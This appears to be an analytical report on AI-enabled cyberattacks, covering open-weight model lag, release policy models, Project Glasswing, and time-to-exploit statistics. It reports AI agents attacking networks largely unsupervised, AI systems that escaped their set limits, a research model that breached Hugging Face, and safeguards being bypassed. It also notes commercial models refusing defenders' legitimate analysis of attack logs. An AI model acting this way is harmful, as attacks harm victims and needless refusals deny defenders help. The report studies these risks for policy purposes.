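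A low price per run can be misleading if most runs fail. V4-Pro was by far the cheapest, but it made less progress on "The Last Ones" than the older Sonnet 4.5. Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Faisal. If its failed runs cost the same, a completed attack costs about $140 on the range it solved 3 times in 10 and about $420 on the one it solved once in 10. Writing new exploits for well-maintained software is more expensive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. None of these sums would deter a criminal group or even most individuals.

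Refusals were not much of an obstacle either. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but DeepSeek V4-Pro declined only a few of AISI's tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro declined none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, reports that GLM-5.2 may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that users who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

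The American models in these comparisons ran without their safeguards, so the test scores overstate the practical gap between closed and open models for a criminal without special access. A weaker open model that answers a request may be more useful to this person than a stronger closed model that blocks it. The open release may even be their first chance to use the skill.

### A constant lag still spreads stronger tools

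A steady lag might sound reassuring, but the models at both ends of it keep improving. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber time horizons, the lag in doublings is

4 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.9 to 7 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 1.5

The best closed model can then complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the best open model can complete. If the closed model's horizon is 2 hours, the open model's is about 40 to 70 minutes. A year later, after another 2.6 doublings, each horizon is almost six times as long, so the closed model can complete tasks of nearly 12 hours and the open model tasks of 4 to 6.5 hours. The lag hasn't changed, so defenders get as much notice as before, but the threat is more serious.

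AISI found a faster rate with larger token budgets, about one doubling every 2.9 months, at which the same lag of 4–7 months is worth 1.4 to 2.4 doublings. Early access to a closed model would then give defenders a bigger advantage while it lasted, but open models would reach any fixed level of skill sooner. The calculation assumes that open models keep following the same curve, so it would no longer hold if AISI's measured lag changed. The lag has already fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. At the slower rate, that is a drop from about 1.3–2.1 doublings to 0.9–1.5, so open models have come closer in ability as well as in time.

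The Kimi results are an example. In July, the best open-weight models could sometimes attack a small network with no defensive software. By November, anyone could download a model that sometimes got past antivirus software. According to Faisal, AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the closed models of December 2026, which include the two that solved Zero Energy.

Attackers will not wait for a downloadable model if they have a faster route. A thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes the developer's monitoring, while someone who buys access through a reseller still faces the developer's filters and may lose the account. Distillation takes longer than either and may not capture the skills that filters block. A lag of 4 to 7 months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for ordinary criminals, but not for states.

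### Does useful adoption take much longer?

Having a model is different from using it well. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products, and adoption, the slow stage in which people and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around them. Regulation and testing slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

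Applied to misuse, the argument implies that preparation adds a long time to the response window. Even with a model that can complete an attack in a test, attackers would still need people who know how to choose targets, fit the model into their operations and turn a break-in into money. The window could therefore be much longer than the open-weight lag.

The usual reply is that attackers avoid most of the constraints that slow hospitals and electricity companies. A hospital has to protect its patients, satisfy regulators and keep old equipment running, and a single serious error can end a project. A criminal needs no approval and can tolerate failure. A tool that works three times in ten is too unreliable to run a power station, but it is quite good for breaking into companies, particularly when each attempt costs $42.

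The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, finds that attackers already use AI where it works well, for example to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. But Sanabria saw little sign in September that they were routinely using it to create attacks on previously unknown flaws. Attackers still earn enough money from flaws that are years old, and they avoid extra work unless forced to do it. Sanabria nevertheless expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes able to do the entire job. On this view, they are holding back because they don't need it yet, and that could change within months if defenders fixed the old flaws or someone sold a convenient tool.

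Some commentators called the wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 "Black October". Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and regards the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). A rise in disclosures shows that people are finding more flaws, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly criminals are adopting open-weight models, because defenders also search for flaws.

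Slow adoption can also hurt the defence, because criminals attack many of the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly. When these institutions are slow to install new protections, the response window is shorter.

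## Whether holding a model back gives defenders time

When a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, defenders have some months before criminals can download a comparable open-weight model. But defenders without access to the closed model have to wait too, and some attackers are hardly delayed. Commey uses an economic model of release decisions to work out who is delayed more and whether a head start for selected defenders is likely to be long enough.

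### Who waits longer

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can use theft and the other shortcuts described above. Defenders the developer has not selected may also find a substitute, but they usually have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is public.

While the developer holds the model back, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at random, at a rate of λ_S a year, and excluded defenders do so at a rate of λ_D. Each rate is constant, so a group's chance of success in the coming week doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for attackers (an average wait of about 13 months) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add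 up.

Commey compares the groups by adding up the time each has access to the model, using a discount rate ρ to give later access less weight.

1. A group that gets a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. That access is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ.
2. T is random. With a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ).
3. The group's expected access is therefore

A = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ, so the group with the higher rate gets more access. An immediate public release would give both groups the full 1/ρ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over excluded defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of ρ = 0.35, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

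### Why release may still be worse

That advantage doesn't make release the better policy, because release also helps people who had no other way to get the model. After t years of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt), and this is the share of the group that a release would have helped. With Commey's starting values and t = 1, the shares are:

| Group | Has a substitute after a year of restriction | Would have gained from release |
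|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Excluded defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | almost none | almost all |

Releasing a model helps excluded defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether society gains depends on how much harm the opportunistic attackers would do and how much protection the defenders would build. Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than excluded defenders if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but each attacker gets five times as much use from the model as a defender does, so release still adds more to attack.

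Commey's near-zero rate for opportunistic attackers is plausible only while no other developer publishes a comparable model. If the open-weight lag is 4 to 7 months, one company's restriction delays these attackers by about that long, plus the time it takes to turn the open model into a convenient tool. The benefit of restriction is then smaller than it appears from the table.

Release is also irreversible, which Commey counts as a separate one-off cost. For the same reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should publish weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be controlled.

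In a simplified version of the model, Commey calculates how fast sophisticated attackers must be before release becomes the better choice:

advantage of release = advantage at λ_S = 0 + K × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ)

K is the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day, so restriction can't prevent more than K of this harm. Faster attackers strengthen the case for release only by reducing how much of it restriction prevents. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses already make release worse than restriction by more than K, release remains worse even when sophisticated attackers get a substitute at once.

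Commey also compares four policies numerically: permanent control, a head start for selected defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. With the starting values, the head start is narrowly better than safeguarded release. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, safeguarded release is best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. Commey chose the input ranges, so these shares are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones. A developer can't use the exercise to choose a policy, but it shows that the speed of attackers is only one of several things to measure.

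### The odds of a successful head start

In a defender-first release, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone else gets it at time τ. The head start protects a defender only if that defender finishes deploying its protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish deploying at a rate of μ per year.

1. The chance of finishing at around time t is μe^(−μt) per unit of time.
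2. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λ_S t).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from 0 to τ gives

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

This is Commey's Proposition 5. The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if there were no public release, and the second is the chance that one of them finishes before τ.

With a head start of half a year and Commey's value for attackers (λ_S = 0.95), the chance of success is 0.808 × 0.916, or about 74%, if deployment takes three months on average (μ = 4). If deployment takes a year on average (μ = 1), the chance is 0.513 × 0.623, or about 32%. Even if the developer never released the model, the chances would rise only to 81% and 51%. All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The two deployment rates are the ends of the range Commey tries.

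The open-weight lag suggests that attackers find a substitute faster than this. If they wait 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range for cyber skills, λ_S is about 2.2 and the two chances fall to 62% and 25%. But a constant rate probably exaggerates the danger in the first weeks, since it implies a 17% chance that attackers find a substitute within a month. If they always waited exactly 5.5 months, the chances would be 84% and 37%. Under either assumption, a defender who needs a year is more likely than not to be late.

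The formula describes one typical deployment, so it doesn't cover the slowest defenders. It also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders.

The idea of a protected period is older than modern AI. In 2008 the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out how long someone who finds a software flaw should wait before making it public, to give the software's maker time to fix it. Makers tend to take longer than is best for society, and a deadline can hurry them. Commey's head start is similar, except that attackers acquire a substitute model instead of rediscovering the flaw.

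In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 model of software flaws, increased investment by both attackers and defenders favours attackers at first but eventually favours defenders, who come to find nearly every flaw an attacker could. If cheap AI searches have the same effect, a head start helps defenders most early on, while many flaws remain to be found.

### Project Glasswing

The main real-world example of giving defenders access to a model first is Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release that model to the public, but it wanted to offer models of the same class once it had strong enough safeguards.

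Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, which brought the total to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

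How long the head start lasted depends on which rival model counts as comparable:

- **About three weeks, counting closed models from other companies.** OpenAI was already finalising a similar model on launch day, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). When AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that the model was already generally available, though it matched only the early version of Mythos Preview.
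- **Nine weeks, counting Anthropic's own public models.** On 9 June, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports, the company began selling Fable 5. This model blocks cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, so its release gave attackers less than the name suggests.
- **About seven months, counting open-weight models.** Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. Epoch AI regards Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

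The last figure is probably the most relevant for criminals who need a model without filters. It is close to the half-year window in the worked example, though it comes only from tests of network attacks.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, but it did not say how many they had fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

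Public data is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
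| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled because reports arrived faster than fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Reporting was also slow, because outside experts had reviewed about 6,400 of the almost 38,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged by November.

The figures could be wrong in either direction. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and more than 3,000 of the reports went out without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. But a patch protects nobody until users install it. The security firm VulnCheck also found patches in Anthropic's records that seem to predate the company's reports, which would mean Glasswing didn't lead to those fixes. In one case, the startup AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied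 a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. The complaint about patching was fair for open-source software at the time, and the 12% patched by November is still low. Companies that repair their own code seem to do much better. Anthropic says business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

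In Commey's terms, μ is high for companies with their own security staff and low for projects that depend on volunteers. This fits the earlier finding that Glasswing helped its large member firms remove flaws before attackers used them. But many other organisations also run the open-source software, and about 4,500 reported flaws in that software had no known patch around the time Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable. Commey warns that without records of what defenders deploy, no one can distinguish a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

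### Does restricting one model restrict the capability?

Critics of restricted access say it controls the wrong thing. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that hacking ability comes from the whole system, including the model, the software around it and the instructions it receives. In the paper, a very small model running inside a purpose-built program found all nine flaws planted in a test target. Without the program's handmade parts, the same model found none that a crash test could confirm. An attacker with good software may therefore need only a much weaker model than the best one.

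Others tried to reproduce the Mythos results. AISLE tested eight models on flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight caught a memory error in the operating system FreeBSD, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Another firm, Vidoc Security, ran a similar test with two public models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. But AISLE's test was much easier than the original search because the models were given the relevant code. Recognising a flaw is also easier than exploiting one, and Epoch found Mythos Preview's clearest lead in exploitation.

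Anthropic raised a version of the same objection in June 2026, when a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, which amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

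Supporters of restriction usually reply to the critics that it still delays less skilled attackers. The small model's success supports this, because almost all of the ability came from parts an expert had built by hand. A state or a skilled criminal group can build such a system, but a novice usually can't, and benefits much more from a model that does the whole job. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* itself calls restriction "necessary but not sufficient". The reply is persuasive until open-weight models catch up or someone sells novices a finished tool.

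Restricting models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own research models, which was running in a test with reduced safeguards. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. We can't tell from one incident how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted open model ready as a backup.

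Defenders abroad also risk suddenly losing access to a model. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it obeyed the June order by switching both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. An open model is safe from such an order, but a small organisation may be unable to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which a state can afford much more easily than a small hospital.

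A developer's interests are a poor guide to how long to restrict a model. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's revenue even when it gives defenders no extra time, whereas a company that publishes its weights can gain users while others suffer the harm from misuse.

Anthropic has since tried to help more defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model for an attack. In October the company added three levels of access for vetted security professionals. In Commey's model, this should raise λ_D while adding little to what opportunistic attackers can do. It doesn't help a defender who can't send code to an American company or has no staff to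 check and install the fixes.

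## How quickly a software flaw becomes an attack

Early access to a strong model helps defenders find flaws, but AI can also speed up attackers at several stages between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. The best-known statistics on attackers' speed combine these stages, and most of the drop in attackers' times has little to do with AI.

### From discovery to attack

In the orderly case, a flaw goes through six steps:

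1. **Discovery.** Someone finds the flaw. A criminal or a spy who finds it first will usually keep it secret.
2. **Private report.** An honest finder tells the software's maker and waits before going public, by custom up to 90 days.
3. **Patch written.** The maker changes the code to remove the flaw.
4. **Patch published.** The maker releases the new version and usually announces the flaw.
5. **Exploit built.** An attacker turns knowledge of the flaw into code that works against a real system.
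6. **Attack.** The attacker uses that code on a victim.

The order of events varies from flaw to flaw. Cyentia Institute's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6*, an older study of 473 flaws that attackers had used, found that only 16% followed the most common order. For more than half of the flaws, exploit code already existed when the flaw entered the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

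AI shortens the time it takes to find software flaws, as the thousands found in Project Glasswing show. This makes it riskier to report a flaw privately and wait for a fix. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the custom of waiting 90 days before disclosing a flaw assumes the finder is probably the only person who has noticed it. That assumption is weaker when many people can use similar models to search the same code.

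AI's best-measured effect is on the time from patch to exploit. A patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, but few people had the skill to work backwards from it to an attack. Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed that bottleneck. In its tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 from a set of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest full attack about 5.7 hours. The 31-minute figure is quoted more widely, but a demonstration often only crashes the machine.

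AI has done less to speed up the installation of patches, because organisations still have to test them and often have to shut down systems to apply them.

### Epoch's test on unshipped Firefox fixes

Attackers can sometimes read a fix before users can install it. Mozilla, for example, adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before releasing them in a new version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the "patch gap". Updating promptly doesn't protect users during this gap, because the fix isn't yet available to install.

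Epoch AI ran the GLM-5.3 test mentioned earlier to see whether an open-weight model could exploit the gap. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes the design. The model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public up to the release date. Epoch told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then gave no further help. Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that could read a private file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

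GLM-5.3 broke all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Firefox has about 200 million users, so at $1,000 per attack the cost per potential victim is negligible.

According to the same Russian item, all six successful attacks also relied on a single unpublished flaw, which the model found anew each time. This makes six successes out of six weaker evidence than they look. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch had reported it and two days before Epoch published its results. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000. The experiment shows that a downloadable model can do this against one major browser, but it doesn't show that anyone with $1,000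 can now exploit every patch gap.

Keeping the details of a flaw secret protects users less than it used to. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla normally keeps its full bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who update slowly. But GLM-5.3 did not need the reports because it could read the code. Epoch recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

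Skilled attackers were exploiting patch gaps before AI models could. In 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found attackers breaking into a Cisco product before Cisco had complete patches for every affected version.

### What time-to-exploit measures

Time-to-exploit is the interval from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. It is negative for a zero-day, a flaw attacked before a patch exists. Three widely quoted series measure it differently.

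Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, measures the mean time from the release of a patch to the exploitation of the flaw. That time was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's yearly report, puts the 2025 estimate at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. The yearly report draws on Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks (Mandiant, 2026), so it covers victims who hired a specialist firm or whose cases otherwise reached one.

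Zero Day Clock is a website by Sergej Epp, the head of security at the software company Sysdig. It reports the median time from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest exploit date in the site's sources. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the site's figures as 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021, from a data set of 3,515 flaws.

The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security firm Rapid7 gives the mean and median time until a flaw enters the catalogue of attacked flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That time includes both the wait for an attack and the wait for CISA to learn of it.

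| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Statistic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | patch released | first known attack | mean | 63 days (2018) to −7 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | entry in the US database | earliest recorded exploit | median, negative times set to zero | 771 days (2018) to 84 days (2021) |
| Rapid7 | flaw disclosed | entry in CISA's catalogue | median | 8.5 to 5 days |
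| Rapid7 | flaw disclosed | entry in CISA's catalogue | mean | 61 to 28.5 days |

In Rapid7's data, the mean fell by more than a month, but the median fell by only three and a half days. Most of the drop in the mean must therefore have come from flaws with very long delays.

### What a negative average hides

Kutscher takes the −7 days to mean that attackers are "routinely" exploiting flaws before a patch exists. A mean can't show that. Suppose attackers use four of ten flaws 30 days before the patch and the other six 8 days after it. The mean is

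[4 × (−30) + 6 × 8] ÷ 10 = −7.2 days

but the median is +8 days. An organisation that installs every patch within a week would be safe from six of the ten attacks, although the mean suggests that patching is always too late. For the other four flaws, faster patching would not help at all. Protection against them has to come from measures that work without a patch, such as dividing the network into sections.

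The mean can also fall without attackers becoming faster. If they had used only two of the ten flaws before a patch, the mean would have been +0.4 days. Two more zero-days lower it by 7.6 days, even though the delay for flaws attacked after a patch is still 8 days. Kutscher links the negative figure to growing use of zero-days, especially by spies who attack network devices such as routers. A planner would learn more from two separate numbers: the share of attacked flaws that are zero-days and the median delay for the rest.

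Zero Day Clock's median has a related problem because the site sets every negative time to zero. If more than half of the flaws are zero-days, the median is zero no matter how long attackers take to exploit the rest. Grimes (2026), in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, cites the site's findings that most exploited flaws are zero-days and that the time from disclosure to first exploitation is under two days. That short time may partly reflect the high share of zero-days.

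### Flaws missing from the data

All three series include only flaws that somebody attacked. Grimes puts these at less than 2% of known flaws, and Rapid7 at 0.8% of disclosures in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The Cyentia Institute found that attacks on only 6% of the exploited flaws it studied ever reached more than one organisation in a hundred. If that rate and Rapid7's 2025 rate both held today, about one disclosed flaw in 2,000 would be attacked that widely. The Cyentia data are old, though, and AI may be making mass attacks easier. A hospital therefore does not face an attack on every new flaw within days, but it can't easily tell in advance which few will be attacked.

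The early years are a poor baseline. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, argues that almost nobody kept systematic records of attacked flaws in 2018. CISA's catalogue began only in November 2021, so a flaw first attacked in 2018 could be recorded three years late. The Zero Day Clock site tries to correct for this with earlier dates from another database, which it describes as a proxy. Jericho also objects that the site does not define "exploit", which can mean a demonstration, reliable attack code or an actual attack. These may be months apart.

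The data for recent years have the opposite bias. The site groups flaws by the year in their catalogue number, and by March 2026 a flaw from 2025 had existed for at most about 15 months, so a delay of 771 days could not yet appear in that year's data. The median for 2025 will probably rise as later attacks on that year's flaws are added.

Most publishers of these figures also sell security products or services. Mandiant investigates break-ins for a fee, and Rapid7 and Sysdig sell security software. The signatories of Zero Day Clock's call to action include several people from security companies, but also Schneier, a critic of the Mythos announcement. A commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it may help explain why firms prefer to advertise −7 days rather than the delay for flaws that had a patch.

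### How much of the change is due to AI

Much of the recorded fall came too early for AI to explain it. Zero Day Clock's median dropped from 771 to 84 days between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Better record-keeping, more zero-days and a more organised criminal market are more likely causes. Mandiant's figure of −7 days is for 2025, the year before Mythos Preview appeared.

The companies disagree about AI's role since then. One of the main conclusions of Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) is that AI has shortened attack timelines. Mandiant found malware that consulted language models during an attack, but Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures. Kutscher's judgement deserves some extra weight because Google also sells AI-based defences and would benefit from the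 opposite conclusion.

Fast attacks don't prove that AI was involved, because skilled people can attack an easy flaw just as quickly without it. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that groups linked to China began attacking a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. Digital Today lists two more cases, in which attackers took 20 hours to exploit a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow and 9 hours 41 minutes to exploit one in a program called Marimo.

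Even when attackers use AI, they may do the most damaging work themselves. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who let a DeepSeek model find targets and start attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which AI systems attacked with little or no supervision, or escaped the limits set for them. That is a small number, but outsiders usually can't see whether an attacker used AI.

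### Two campaigns run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. It sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its findings, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation, ban the accounts and notify victims. The case is good evidence that one team can attack many targets at once, but it provides no figure for time-to-exploit, because the group relied mostly on existing tools rather than newly published flaws.

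The PaperCut campaign has much better timings. PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). Four days later another attacker, probably Russian-speaking, started work with hundreds of AI agents. They ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. GreyNoise (2026), a firm that monitors attacks through its own decoy machines, reconstructed the timeline:

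| Event | Time since the attacker began |
|---|---|
| Empty workspace created, patched and unpatched software downloaded | 0 |
| First real victim, in Australia | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| Full control of that victim's network | about 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Mass campaign starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour | about 17 hours 45 minutes |
| Last recorded break-in | about 49 hours |

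The attacker broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational institutions, probably because such institutions are PaperCut's main customers. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* uses files the attacker left exposed to confirm that AI was involved. The files record finished steps, failures and moments when the user interrupted the AI, so a person was still supervising it.

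AI's new contribution in this campaign was to shorten the stage from a known flaw to hundreds of victims, which time-to-exploit does not measure. Other attackers had used the flaws before the patch, so a database would record a negative time even without the AI agents. The patch had been available for four days when the attacker compromised the first of these victims, so an organisation that installed it within three days would have avoided this attacker. Most of that time passed before the attacker started work, and a similar group that began on the day of the patch would leave defenders only hours to install it.

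A less capable attacker can achieve similar scale. Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon considers this attacker unsophisticated.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In August 2026, an audit paid for by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit two serious flaws that had been in PHP's code for years. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers planned a coordinated release, but details leaked, and they published the patches on 21 October. Amazon then found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoy machines on 17 October, while the flaws were still supposed to be secret. The company doesn't know how the attacker learned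 of them.

The security firm Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the end of the day. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a separate set of decoys received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. Neither Amazon nor OffSeq could show that these early attempts would have worked on a real server, and OffSeq's decoys were too simple for any attack to succeed.

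Successful attacks came more slowly. By 22 October, the firm Defiant, which protects more than 5 million websites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts without finding one confirmed break-in. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported 35 successful attacks on a researcher's decoys, which he had set up to favour the attacker. Unit 42 had meanwhile withdrawn a claim that the flaws were used in an attack on a European government agency. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in a campaign against targets in four countries.

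Time-to-exploit for these flaws is therefore −4 days if measured to the first attempt, or up to a week if measured to the first publicly reported victims, who may have been attacked some days before the reports. An analyst who wanted to show a collapse in response times would choose the −4 days. Amazon uses the date of the first attempt to argue that organisations should now measure their patching times in hours, and that the usual limits of 7 or 30 days for critical flaws assume a delay before attacks that no longer exists.

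AI's clearest contribution in this case was helping the defenders in the August audit. The maintainers then had about two months to prepare a patch in secret, but the leak cut that period short. There is no evidence that the 17 October attacker used AI.

### Speed inside a network

An attacker who has broken into one machine still has to reach something valuable. Criminals often divide this work, with one group breaking in and another stealing data or locking the victim's files for ransom. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to better cooperation. The first group now often installs its partner's tools immediately, so no later hand-off is needed. The 22-second figure therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to take over a network.

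In more than 750 incidents from 2025, Unit 42 found that attackers could be taking data out within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. Unit 42 credits AI with much of the acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's view of the same year.

The PaperCut agents gained full control of a network in 5 to 144 minutes, but at only 12 of the 395 organisations. At some of the others, the attacker had not yet followed up. In one case a web firewall stopped the attack completely, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security measures still work against AI agents. A defender who needs an hour to detect and respond (D + R in Schwartau's terms) would have been in time for the slowest of these takeovers but far too late for the fastest.

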